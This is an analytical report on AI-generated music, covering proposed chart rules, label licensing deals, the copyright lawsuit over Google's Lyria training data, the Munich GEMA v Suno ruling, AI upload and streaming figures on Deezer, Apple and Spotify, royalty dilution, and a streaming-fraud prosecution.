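Chart compilers would have to exclude a recording if they had "reason to believe" that it failed any of these, even without proof.

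A song generated with Lyria from a one-line prompt would fail the second condition. François K's way of working might meet it, but his song would still have to meet the first, which depends on the unresolved question of Google's training data. An AI singer could also be a problem, because under a voluntary labelling scheme that record industry bodies had introduced earlier in July, a track counts as AI-generated if AI produced the lead vocal, even when a person wrote the song.

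The proposed rules would be difficult to enforce. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) noted that artists would have to declare every AI tool they had used, and that the industry has fully licensed only a small minority of these tools. According to the article, chart compilers would probably still cooperate, because many belong to record industry trade groups or depend on labels as clients.

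ARIA (2026), the trade body behind Australia's official charts, adopted similar rules on 25 August, and they took effect with the chart dated 31 August, according to the German broadcaster DW. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said the charts should keep room for artists who use AI tools, but that music "generated wholesale" by services built on artists' recordings was a different matter.

Such rules affect publicity much more than income. A song that ARIA excludes from its charts can stay on Spotify and keep earning royalties. But chart positions help labels market records, and Complete Music Update suggested that the same principles might later apply to gold and platinum awards.

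### Why a company can license AI and oppose AI uploads

A record label can sign a deal with one AI company and sue another without contradicting itself, because labels make much of their money by controlling who can use their recordings. When an AI company trains on those recordings without permission, the label loses the fee that a licensed company would pay, and the resulting songs compete with the label's own for the same pool of royalties. Impersonations are worse because they also use the artist's name.

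As a distributor, Believe has an incentive to provide AI because many of its artists may want to use it. But Ladegaillerie also argued that anyone who distributes infringing music is liable for it, and warned less careful distributors that they were creating a "litigation time bomb".

Companies still disagree about what should happen to the songs that licensed models produce. Universal favours a "walled garden", in which users can't take a song out of the service that made it. Ladegaillerie thinks this suits fans who want to play with an artist's work, but not artists who use AI in their own recordings and need to release them. Lyria isn't a walled garden, since its users can download their songs.

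The German collecting society GEMA celebrated its court victory over Suno in *Court rules in favour of music creators*, but it also sells AI developers a licensed dataset of music for training.

This position is weak because a licence solves only some of the problems the companies complain about. Ladegaillerie objected in April that unlicensed AI tracks created legal risk, polluted listeners' experience and helped people commit streaming fraud. A licence addresses the legal risk, but a licensed model can still produce dull songs in bulk, and bots can still play them. Believe's agreement with Suno mentions download limits, which might reduce the volume.

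A licence also does not guarantee that musicians are happy with the deal. In June 2026, 31 organisations representing artists, songwriters and managers complained in an open letter that labels and publishers were signing AI deals without properly consulting them. Some musicians had learned by email that their company had opted them in by default. The organisations wanted a right to refuse, clear information before any deal, and a statement of how the money would be divided. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) observed that the organisations were making the same demands of labels that labels make of AI companies. The major labels had promised to seek consent for voice clones and remixes, but not for training in general. IFPI, the global record industry body, replied by condemning AI companies that steal music and did not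 address the complaint about consent.

The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner on 5 June, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio "without compensation or credit", as Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music* reported.

### Who has commented on Lyria itself

No musicians' union, major label or collecting society appears to have commented publicly on Lyria 3 Pro specifically. The union's lawsuit concerns Suno and Udio, and GEMA's case was against Suno. The closest statement from an industry body came in September 2025, when the ICMP, which represents music publishers worldwide, accused Google and several other technology companies of illegally scraping songs to train AI. MusicRadar's *The largest intellectual property theft in human history* covered the accusation five months before Lyria 3 came out. The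 clearest objection to Lyria by name came from the independent musicians who sued Google.

The major labels may have stayed silent partly because of their existing ties to Google. Universal was a partner in YouTube's Music AI Incubator in 2023. Later that year, Universal and Warner worked with YouTube on the first version of Dream Track, which used Lyria to imitate the voices of singers such as Charli XCX and John Legend. Complete Music Update's *Google had every opportunity to train its AI legally* describes both projects. Labels with such ties may prefer to raise any objections in private.

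A simpler explanation is that Suno had a much bigger presence on streaming services. Music Business Worldwide's article on Believe's block cited a review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, which concluded that more than 90% of the most popular AI tracks there came from Suno.

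## Did Google have permission to train Lyria on the music it used?

Google says it trained Lyria 3 on material that it and YouTube have "a right to use under our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law". Terms of service and partner agreements are agreements with somebody, though not necessarily the musician, while applicable law can allow Google to use music without its owners' agreement. Google has not disclosed how much of its training music falls under each, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Google had permission to use, or whether it paid for any.

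In June, Google's lawyers argued in court that musicians license their songs to the company. The launch reports that mentioned "licensed data" were therefore closer to Google's position than they had seemed, although the lawyers were referring to the licence people accept when they upload a video to YouTube.

### What people agree to when they upload

In response to a lawsuit by independent musicians, Google's lawyers argued on 8 June 2026 that the musicians had already authorised the conduct they were suing over (Google, 2026). The lawyers said that anyone who uploads a video gives YouTube a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license" to use it. This license lets YouTube and its affiliates, including Google, copy and distribute the content and make derivative works from it.

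The musicians may have consented legally, but few of them probably knew what they were consenting to. Some accepted versions of the terms from 2008 or 2012, long before Google offered a song generator. Those versions allowed YouTube to use uploads in connection with its own business and that of its affiliates. Google cited a 2022 case in New York in which a judge dismissed copyright claims because of the same licence wording. The first Lyria model came out a year later, so the ruling didn't settle whether an affiliate's "business" includes training a product that competes with the uploader.

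The licence is "royalty-free", so Google owes nothing for using it. Google also pointed out that YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, but that money was presumably for plays rather than for training.

The licence can only cover rights that the uploader has. A band that uploads a cover version can't give permission on the songwriter's behalf, and a fan who uploads someone else's album can't give permission at all.

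It also applies mainly to people who upload directly. Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* explained that record labels and distributors negotiate their own licences with YouTube. These licences presumably give Google much less freedom to train on their music. Many independent musicians, who have less bargaining power, send a song to YouTube Music through a distributor and also upload the video themselves. If Google is right, uploading the video gives it broader rights to train on their music than the negotiated licences presumably do.

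Google has not confirmed that it trained Lyria on YouTube uploads. It has acknowledged training Gemini and its video model Veo on YouTube content, according to ChatAI's *Google Says YouTube Uploads May Be Fair Game for AI Training*. Google declined to comment when The Verge asked about Lyria in June, the Russian technology site Ferra.ru (2026) reported in *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ*.

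### What Google's partners agreed to

The best-known agreement is between YouTube and Universal Music. Music Business Worldwide dates it to 2025 and quotes Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, who said it included "really important guardrails and protection for our artists and writers around gen AI content". That could equally mean that Universal allowed training under certain conditions, forbade it, or only restricted what Google's models may produce. The public details of the deal include no price for training and no explanation of how Universal would share any such money with its artists.

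Even a clear licence from a label wouldn't show that its artists had agreed. In June, 31 musicians' and managers' organisations made this complaint about AI deals.

In January 2024, Billboard reported that Google had trained on major-label recordings before it approached the labels about licences. Billboard had four sources with direct knowledge of the negotiations, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of independent musicians. The report came out two years before Lyria 3, and Google may have signed deals or changed its training data since. It is still a reason not to assume that a partner agreement came before the training.

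Google has been more specific about the training data for another music model, Magenta RealTime, which it released in June 2025. It trained that model on about 190,000 hours of stock music under permissive licences. Loevy & Loevy argue that Lyria sings and covers more genres than Magenta RealTime because Google trained it on copyrighted recordings. That might be part of the explanation, but the models could differ in many other ways, so Lyria's greater abilities are weak evidence about its training data.

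### What the law may allow without permission

In the United States, "applicable law" probably refers mainly to fair use, a defence that allows some copying without consent or payment. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

They have not reached a consistent view of AI training. Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, a summary by a law professor at the University of Utah, lists three decisions as of 30 July:

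- In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, the judge rejected fair use. An appeal court heard arguments in June.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted that training a language model was fair use, but not that Anthropic could build a general library from pirated books. The two sides then settled.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued their case badly.

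None of the three involved a model that generates music. Music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics is somewhat closer. At a hearing in October, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Complete Music Update noted that Google's request to dismiss the musicians' case did not rely on fair use. But the *Joint Initial Status Report* by the two sides' lead lawyers (Kimbarovsky and Schapiro, 2026) lists fair use among the defences Google expected to use.

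### The independent musicians' lawsuit

The musicians sued Google on 6 March 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) describes David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, as the group's leader. The case is officially called *Kogon v. Google*, after the New York singer-songwriter Sam Kogon. It is a proposed class action, so the group can represent other musicians only if the judge certifies the class. All but one of the plaintiffs had already sued Suno and Udio.

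They filed 19 days before Google released Lyria 3 Pro, so their complaint concerns Lyria 3 and earlier tools. They argued that even 30-second clips were long enough to compete for work in adverts, podcasts and games. Lyria 3 Pro can make tracks up to three minutes long, which presumably strengthens that argument.

The musicians mainly claim that Google copied recordings, compositions and lyrics without permission in order to train its models. They also allege that Google removed information identifying the owners, got around technical protections, and extracted "voiceprints" in breach of an Illinois law on biometric data. They want Google to pay damages, destroy the training datasets and, if necessary, delete or modify the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned.

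The complaint's most striking figures are 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music. They come from two Google research papers about older systems:

| System | What Google's researchers described, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| MuLan (2022) | About 44 million clips of 30 seconds, taken from some 50 million internet music videos, or nearly 370,000 hours |
| MusicLM (2023) | Five million clips totalling 280,000 hours |

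The MusicLM clips average more than three minutes, so many of them may have been whole songs. Loevy & Loevy say neither paper mentions a licence, but neither paper is about Lyria, and Google could have trained Lyria on different music. The figures for clips and hours are totals for the two datasets, and the musicians don't know how many of their own songs were included, if any. Bloomberg Law's report made the figures sound more damning by describing them as clips and hours of "the artists' music" that Lyria 3 had used.

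The musicians also allege that Google used recordings from Content ID, the YouTube system that rights holders use to find unauthorised copies of their music. Its database holds more than 50 million reference files. Owners supplied those files to protect their work, so using them to train Lyria would be a particularly serious breach of trust. But the lawyers make the allegation "on information and belief", which means they don't yet have direct proof.

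The evidence that Google knew about the legal risk is stronger. Google held back MusicLM in early 2023, citing concerns about the misappropriation of creative work, then released it four months later. The four researchers it credited as core contributors to the first Lyria left to found Udio, which the record industry sued in June 2024. None of this shows that Google broke the law, but the company would struggle to claim that it didn't foresee the risk.

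### Google's defence

Besides citing the upload licence, Google argues that the musicians are guessing. It calls their claim an "unsupported hypothesis" based only on their songs being on YouTube while the company was developing Lyria. Complete Music Update objected that the musicians have to guess because Google keeps its training data secret, and that Google is now using that secrecy as a defence.

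The usual way to find out what Google trained Lyria on would be discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. Google said in May that it would ask to postpone discovery until the judge had ruled on its motion to dismiss. If he accepts Google's argument about YouTube's terms, the copyright claims could end without the public finding out.

Google also points out that the musicians have not identified any Lyria song that copies one of theirs. This is a strong reply to their claims about what the model produces, but not to the claim about training, because that copying would have happened before anyone generated a song. Several of Google's other arguments are narrower, such as that Michael Mell and the members of the band Directrix had not registered their copyrights before they sued, which American law normally requires.

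Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* treats the licence as Google's central argument, but the company's lawyers concede in a footnote that the licence doesn't cover the biometric claim, which they oppose on other grounds. The May status report also lists as an open question whether the musicians uploaded their work and accepted the terms.

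ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) lists the case as still before Judge Sunil Harjani on 31 August, with no ruling noted. As of May, the two sides had held no settlement talks.

### The Munich ruling against Suno

A German court has gone much further in a case about a rival model. The collecting society GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs and obtained them by stream-ripping, or saving YouTube streams as permanent files, according to *GEMA v Suno* (2026) by the law firm Bristows.

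GEMA's staff and lawyers tested Suno by entering a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, without describing the melody or harmony. They needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for the other four songs, as PPC Land reported in *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026).

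The judges' reasoning had four main parts:

1. **The model contained the songs.** It could reproduce melodies that weren't in the prompts, so the judges inferred that it had memorised them. They treated this as copying, much as an MP3 is a copy even though it discards some of the sound. Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, so the copying took place there.
2. **The exception for data mining didn't apply.** German and EU law lets people copy works to analyse patterns in them, but the judges held that this doesn't extend to keeping the works inside a model. Suno also lacked lawful access, because it had got around YouTube's technical protection.
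3. **Suno was responsible for the outputs.** Its users had supplied only simple prompts, and the model had determined the music.
4. **Fair use didn't excuse the training in the United States.** The judges applied American law themselves. They found that the outputs closely resembled the originals and competed with them.

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training, including in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It based its authority over training in the United States on a German law about collecting societies, so a label or an individual musician couldn't rely on that law.

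GEMA announced that American law requires AI companies to get licences from it, but the judges didn't go that far. They limited their reading of fair use to "this specific case", and a German court's reading doesn't bind American judges. The judgment is not final. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reported that Suno would explore all options, including an appeal, but by December there seems to have been no public report that it had filed one.

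### Would the same reasoning apply to Lyria?

Google's filters would make GEMA's test much harder to repeat because they block requests for copyrighted lyrics, which GEMA put into every prompt. But Constantin's comparison between these filters and the Suno ruling is only partly right, because the Munich case was about compositions, not lyrics or voices. Google's check of finished songs against existing content is more relevant. Google has not explained how this check works. It could miss a famous tune with a new singer and arrangement if it looks for matching recordings, but it might catch one if it compares melodies.

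Even a perfect output filter would leave a memorised song inside the model, and the Munich judges treated that storage as an infringement in itself. But they inferred the storage from the model's outputs, so someone suing over a well-filtered model would need other evidence, perhaps from testing it with the filters off. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026), the court ruled that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works from relatively simple prompts. The judges also accepted that "not all models memorize their training data". So the decision doesn't establish that training Lyria was illegal, even if Google used GEMA's songs.

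The filters could also help Google argue fair use. The Munich judges distinguished Suno from Anthropic and Meta because nobody had shown that those two companies' models produced close copies of the books. Lyria would look more like those models if its filters work. But a song that copies nobody can still take work from musicians, and the judge in the Meta case was worried about this kind of competition.

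Google is also in a better position than Suno on access to recordings, because it owns YouTube and doesn't need to rip streams from it. But the licence uploaders grant YouTube may not help Google much against GEMA, since the person who uploads a recording often doesn't control the rights to the composition.

As a separate safeguard, Google has a rule that an artist's name in a prompt serves only as "broad inspiration." This seems reasonable, since copyright doesn't protect a general style. Loevy & Loevy object that the name still influences the result, which Google more or less admits. That doesn't necessarily mean Google trained Lyria on the artist's recordings, because the software that rewrites prompts could replace the name with a description of the style. The rule and the filters make Lyria less likely to copy a particular song or singer, but they can't serve as permission for training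 that has already happened.

Other European courts may not follow the Munich court. In November 2025, the High Court of England and Wales found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. The EU's highest court is considering memorisation and the data mining exception in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google over Gemini. Its decision could matter more for Lyria than the Suno ruling, because it would guide courts across the EU.

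## How many AI tracks are uploaded to streaming services, and how many are played?

Distributors now send Deezer nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, around half of the music it receives. Such tracks get 1% to 3% of its streams. Deezer is much smaller than Spotify, but it has published its count regularly since January 2025. Many of the upload figures in coverage of Lyria come from Deezer, though they are sometimes attributed to another company.

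### Deezer's count

Deezer started counting AI tracks when it launched its AI-music detector. The first figure in the table below comes from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer*, and the second comes from its *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer*. The later upload figures come from Deezer's press releases. The column for other tracks is calculated from the two columns before it.

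| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks a day (calculated) | AI share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | 0.5% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | 1–3% |
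| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – | 1–3% |

Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share of uploads gives the total. In January 2025, Deezer received 10,000 AI tracks a day, or 10% of uploads. The total was therefore about 100,000 a day, including 90,000 other tracks. By April 2026, when Deezer published *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the total had grown to about 170,000 a day. Daily uploads of AI tracks had increased by 65,000, and daily uploads of other tracks by about 5,000. On these figures, AI tracks added to other uploads rather than replacing them.

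September 2025 is the exception, with only 77,000 other tracks a day. Rounding could explain most of the difference. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) gave the AI count as "over 30,000". If the true number was 36,000, there would be about 93,000 other tracks, in line with the other months. By November, Deezer (2025) was reporting more than 50,000 AI tracks. People may also have released less music in late summer, but one month of rounded figures is poor evidence of that.

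The other tracks include songs that musicians made partly with AI, which Deezer doesn't usually tag, and any fully AI-generated tracks that its detector missed. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers had acknowledged the tool could only detect songs from certain generators. The number of recordings made without any AI could therefore have fallen without changing the column, if AI-assisted songs took their place.

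Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gave an average of 90,000 AI tracks a day in June, but put them in the majority only "at peak level". If other uploads were still about 95,000 a day, AI tracks averaged around 49% of the total in June and passed half on the busiest days. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported the peak as the share for the whole month. The mistake was easy to make because Deezer's own headline left out the qualification, and the difference is only a percentage point or two.

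It's harder to tell what has happened since June. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports Deezer's October figures, which match the July ones almost word for word. They may be the same measurement, so they don't show that growth has stopped.

In the October release, Deezer also says it detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. In January, Deezer (2026) had put the total for 2025 at 13.4 million, which leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day. That is well above any daily figure Deezer has published. Deezer hasn't explained the gap, but it may have scanned older music already in its catalogue or rechecked recent uploads with a better detector. The daily figures are probably the better guide to new uploads.

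### Do other companies find as much?

Distributors usually send the same recording to several services, so adding the services' counts together would count some tracks more than once. The overlap also means each service's figures can be used as a rough check on the others'. Deezer's share is the highest available.

Apple Music built its own detection system. Oliver Schusser, the head of Apple Music, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI", according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. Deezer's figure that month was 44%. Apple's could be as high, but Schusser would then more naturally have said "more than 40%".

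SubmitHub, a site where musicians pitch songs to playlists and blogs, found much less AI music. It ran its own detector on more than a million tracks released in July 2026, and MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reported that 23.2% were fully AI-generated. Another 15.3% contained AI-generated audio that people had modified or processed.

SubmitHub's sample was large, but Deezer was probably receiving more than five million tracks a month by then, and a sample that missed many of the accounts that upload in bulk would give a lower share. The two companies may also classify songs differently. SubmitHub might count a lightly edited AI song as partly AI, and Deezer might count it as fully AI. The three counts suggest that AI now makes somewhere between a quarter and a half of new releases, and even the lowest count supports the critics' claim of a flood.

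### How much people play

Most of the AI tracks that Deezer receives are never streamed there. In July, the company said it would start removing AI tracks that had gone six months without a play, along with those used for streaming fraud.

Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* put the AI share of Deezer's streams at around 0.5% in November 2025, and by January it was between 1% and 3%. Daily AI uploads grew by only about a fifth in that time, while the share of streams at least doubled, so uploads alone can't explain the increase. Deezer gave no reason for it, but it could reflect more fake plays, a few popular AI songs or Deezer detecting more AI tracks. Deezer counted up to 85% of plays on AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, so the share that people listened to is smaller than these figures.

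Apple's figures are also low. Schusser put AI music at less than 0.5% of listening in April, and Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter* quoted the company in May as saying "significantly less than 1%". Sam Duboff, who heads Spotify's marketing and policy for the music business, said in September 2025 that songs made mainly from prompts had a "de minimis level of engagement", but he gave no percentage.

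The companies explain the low figures differently. Deezer credits its policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Duboff thought that music made with little effort tends to be poor and so doesn't find an audience. Each explanation suits the company that offers it, since Deezer sells its detector to other businesses and Spotify was defending a policy that lets AI songs stay. Deezer's policy probably does reduce plays, because many listeners find new music through recommendations. But the policy was already in force when the share was 0.5%, and the share still rose later.

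Another explanation is that new music of any kind gets few plays. The upload share covers only the tracks that arrived that day, whereas the stream share covers everything people play, including decades of famous records. A new song by an unknown human singer competes with those records too. A fairer test would measure what share of plays went to AI tracks among songs uploaded in, say, the past year. None of the three services appears to have published that figure. Comparing AI's half of uploads with its 1–3% of streams may therefore understate how popular AI songs are relative to songs by human newcomers.

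AI tracks can reach many people even if they account for a small share of streams. Deezer looked at more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 and found that nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought from other services (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

More than half of listeners could have an AI song in their playlists even if AI music is a tiny part of what they hear. Suppose three in every thousand songs people save are AI-generated, and someone has saved 300 songs. If AI songs were scattered at random, which they aren't in real playlists, that person would have about a 59% chance of having at least one. Both figures are compatible with Powell's prediction that not many people will willingly listen to *much* AI music.

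### The 50,000 tracks "to Spotify"

The daily count that Engadget attributed to Spotify matches Deezer's for November 2025, and Spotify does not appear to have published it, so ArtistDirect was right to credit Deezer. The count was out of date by the time Lyria 3 Pro came out, because Deezer had raised it to 60,000 in January. The 44% that iMagazine quoted in September dated from April.

Engadget may still have been roughly right about the scale. Someone who uploads an AI song through a distributor has little reason to leave out Spotify, the largest service, so it could easily receive at least as many AI tracks as Deezer.

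The closest thing to an official Spotify figure covers all uploads, not just AI tracks. Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks* reported that Duboff, on a visit to Australia in July 2026, said the service received around 100,000 new songs a day and that a growing number of them were made with AI. TechSpot misreported this as bots uploading 100,000 "songs" a day, which would mean that human musicians uploaded none of them.

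Duboff's number is hard to reconcile with Deezer's, which implies about 170,000 uploads a day in April. He may have used an old round number or left out tracks that Spotify's filters had stopped.

### The 75 million removed tracks

Engadget's other figure did come from Spotify, but it counts spam rather than AI songs. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* listed the tactics Spotify's new spam filter would look for, including bulk uploads, posting the same recording many times with altered details, gaming the search results, and making tracks just over 30 seconds long. AI makes most of these easier, but spammers can do all of them with ordinary recordings.

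"Removed" is also imprecise, because Spotify's filters caught some of the tracks before they appeared on the service, as ZME Science's *Spotify concedes AI is flooding its platform* and The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* explained. It is therefore misleading to compare the 75 million with Spotify's catalogue of about 100 million songs, as several reports did, and conclude that spam had nearly overrun the service.

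Spotify has not said how many of the 75 million were AI-generated, but Deezer's count suggests that a minority were. Deezer found 13.4 million AI tracks in all of 2025, less than a fifth of Spotify's total, and it was receiving far fewer AI tracks a day for most of the period Spotify's figure covers. Spotify presumably attracts more spam because it has more listeners, and Deezer's detector will have missed some AI tracks, but the combined effect would have to be very large for most of the 75 million to be AI songs.

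The misreading began almost at once, when MusicRadar's report on the September announcement, *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*, described the tracks as "AI-created". Spotify had encouraged the confusion by including the figure in a post about protecting artists from AI, where it also complained of "slop".

In July 2026, Duboff described mass-produced uploads as "AI slop" and immediately afterwards said that Spotify had removed over 75 million spammy tracks "in the last year". TechSpot reported this as 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 alone. Ten months after the original announcement, TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) reported that the company had "now" removed them.

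Duboff was most likely repeating the old total, since he used the same number and almost the same words. Taken literally, his remark gives a new total for a new year, which is possible because "over 75 million" has no upper limit and could describe both years' totals. But nothing in his remarks suggests that Spotify had counted again, so it would be a mistake to add the two figures together to get 150 million.

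The figure also conflicts with the other one he gave on that visit. Removing 75 million tracks in a year means removing about 205,000 a day, about twice the 100,000 he said arrive. Both can be right only if the 100,000 excludes tracks that the filters block, or if Spotify also removed many older tracks.

### How much of it comes from Lyria?

No public count separates Lyria's songs from those of Suno or Udio. Deezer and Apple could probably produce one, because both say they can tell which model made a track. Deezer names Suno, Udio and Riffusion as generators its tool recognises, but not Lyria. It might count a Lyria song as an AI track or as one of the 95,000 others, depending on how well the tool detects songs from unfamiliar models.

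The timing of the growth in uploads gives some indirect evidence of Lyria's effect. AI uploads to Deezer had already grown sixfold by January 2026, the month before Google released the earlier, 30-second version of Lyria 3. The fastest growth between any two of Deezer's reports came in autumn 2025, when the daily count rose by about 20,000 in two months. It rose by about 15,000 between the April report and June, after Lyria 3 Pro came out. That was faster than over the winter, so Lyria could have contributed, but Suno and Lyria's other rivals were available throughout.

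If Deezer's detector were missing a large number of Lyria songs, the number of uploads it didn't flag as AI would have jumped. That number hadn't jumped by 20 April, when the calculated figure was within about 2,000 a day of January's. But Lyria 3 Pro had been out for less than four weeks by then, and Google had only just begun to offer it to people without a Gemini subscription.

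## How much money do AI tracks take from musicians?

Fully AI-generated tracks probably take about 1% of royalties or less on Deezer and Apple Music, the only two services that have published figures on how much people play them. AI may cost musicians more in production music, where a generated song can replace a licence fee or a commission, but nobody seems to have measured that loss. The best-known number in the debate is a forecast that AI could put about a quarter of musicians' income at risk by 2028, and most of that income comes from outside music streaming services.

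In the survey Wendel reported in November 2026, 69% of respondents across eight countries thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. It could do so by taking a share of the royalty pool, by helping fraudsters collect money for fake plays, or by replacing music that someone would otherwise have paid a musician for.

### Dilution of the royalty pool

Most services split royalties in proportion to plays, so every paid play of an AI track slightly reduces everyone else's share. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) described musicians' worry about this. LAist reported that several artists' rights groups complained about dilution in a February 2026 open letter called "Say No To Suno".

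Suppose a service has €100 million to share out, and people play human recordings 9.8 billion times. Each play is worth just over one cent, so an artist with a million plays gets €10,204. Another 200 million plays of AI tracks would bring the total to 10 billion, 2% of it AI. If the service pays for all of them, each play is worth one cent and the artist gets €10,000. If it demonetises 85% of the AI plays, only 30 million of them count, and the artist gets about €10,173.

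| Share of AI plays that the service pays for | Paid AI plays | Payment for 1 million human streams | Artist's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI plays exist | 0 | €10,204 | – |
| 15% | 30 million | €10,173 | €31 (0.3%) |
| 50% | 100 million | €10,101 | €103 (1%) |
| 100% | 200 million | €10,000 | €204 (2%) |

The 15% case uses Deezer's maximum figure for fraud. Deezer said in January that "up to 85%" of AI plays were fraudulent in 2025, "depending on the month", so in some months it must have paid for more than 15% of them.

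The example assumes that the pool stays the same size, that the AI plays are in addition to the human ones, and that the service divides the money purely pro rata. It also assumes that the artist receives the whole payment, although a label or distributor would often take a cut first.

Real services modify the pro-rata system. Since 2024, for example, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. This rule weakens an argument in ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), that a million songs with one stream each are economically the same as one song with a million streams. On Spotify the million songs would earn nothing. Even under pure pro-rata payment they would lose money, because generating them with Lyria 3 Pro would cost $80,000, several times what a million streams earn in the example. Still,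 it is generally true that someone who can make songs very cheaply doesn't need any of them to be a hit.

The assumption that AI plays are additional matters more. If 200 million AI plays instead replaced plays of human recordings, keeping the total at 10 billion, a stream would still be worth one cent. Only the musicians whose songs people stopped playing would lose money. A pianist who records music for studying and drops from a million streams to 800,000 would lose €2,000, nearly ten times the worst loss in the table.

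Human musicians as a group lose €2 million in both versions, because the service pays that much for the AI tracks. As long as the pool stays the same size, their combined loss equals the payments to AI tracks, so it can be estimated from AI's share of *paid* streams without knowing what people would otherwise have played.

On Apple Music, AI tracks got less than 0.5% of listening in April, so they could have taken no more than about 0.5% of royalties even if Apple paid for every play. Their share could be higher on Deezer, where they get 1% to 3% of streams. At 3%, AI tracks would get just under 0.5% of royalties if Deezer demonetised 85% of their plays, and about 1.5% if it demonetised half. At 1%, those shares would be 0.15% and 0.5%.

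In July, Deezer described the effect on human artists' royalties on its service as "minimal". The company has a commercial reason to say so, but its figures are consistent with that, at least for an average artist. The pianist could still be losing a substantial amount, and neither company appears to have published AI's share of plays by genre.

### Fraud

AI tracks can also earn money without anyone listening to them. *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), an article by the American law firm Venable, explains that streaming services are especially vulnerable to fake plays because they pay royalties from a shared pool, so each fake play diverts money from real artists.

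Anyone who wants to fake millions of plays needs a lot of songs, which AI can generate. A million plays of one song by an unknown artist would look suspicious, but ten plays each of 100,000 songs would look like ordinary traffic across a large catalogue.

The News International's coverage of Lyria 3 Pro cited the American fraud case of Michael Smith. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Smith used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks and set up thousands of accounts to stream them continuously. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) put the number of bot accounts at up to 10,000 at a time.

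According to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud*, Smith estimated that his bots could generate 661,440 streams a day, worth more than $1.2 million a year. That is about half a cent per stream. Spread over 200,000 tracks, those streams would come to about three plays per track per day, which few people would notice. Each track would also just pass Spotify's current minimum of 1,000 streams a year.

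The operation was apparently larger at other times. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reported 80.9 million fake streams in one month of 2023, or about 2.7 million a day. Music Business Worldwide called the lower number the peak, but it may have been an estimate from an earlier stage.

Smith collected more than $8 million. On 19 March 2026, six days before Google released Lyria 3 Pro, he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit about that much. On 6 October, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), which described the case as the first criminal prosecution of its kind. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, but the music industry still welcomed the sentence, as Cooke (2026) reported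 in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes part of American songwriters' streaming royalties, said it identified Smith's fraud early, challenged him and stopped the royalties it handles from reaching him. So the $8 million presumably came mostly from payments for the recordings.

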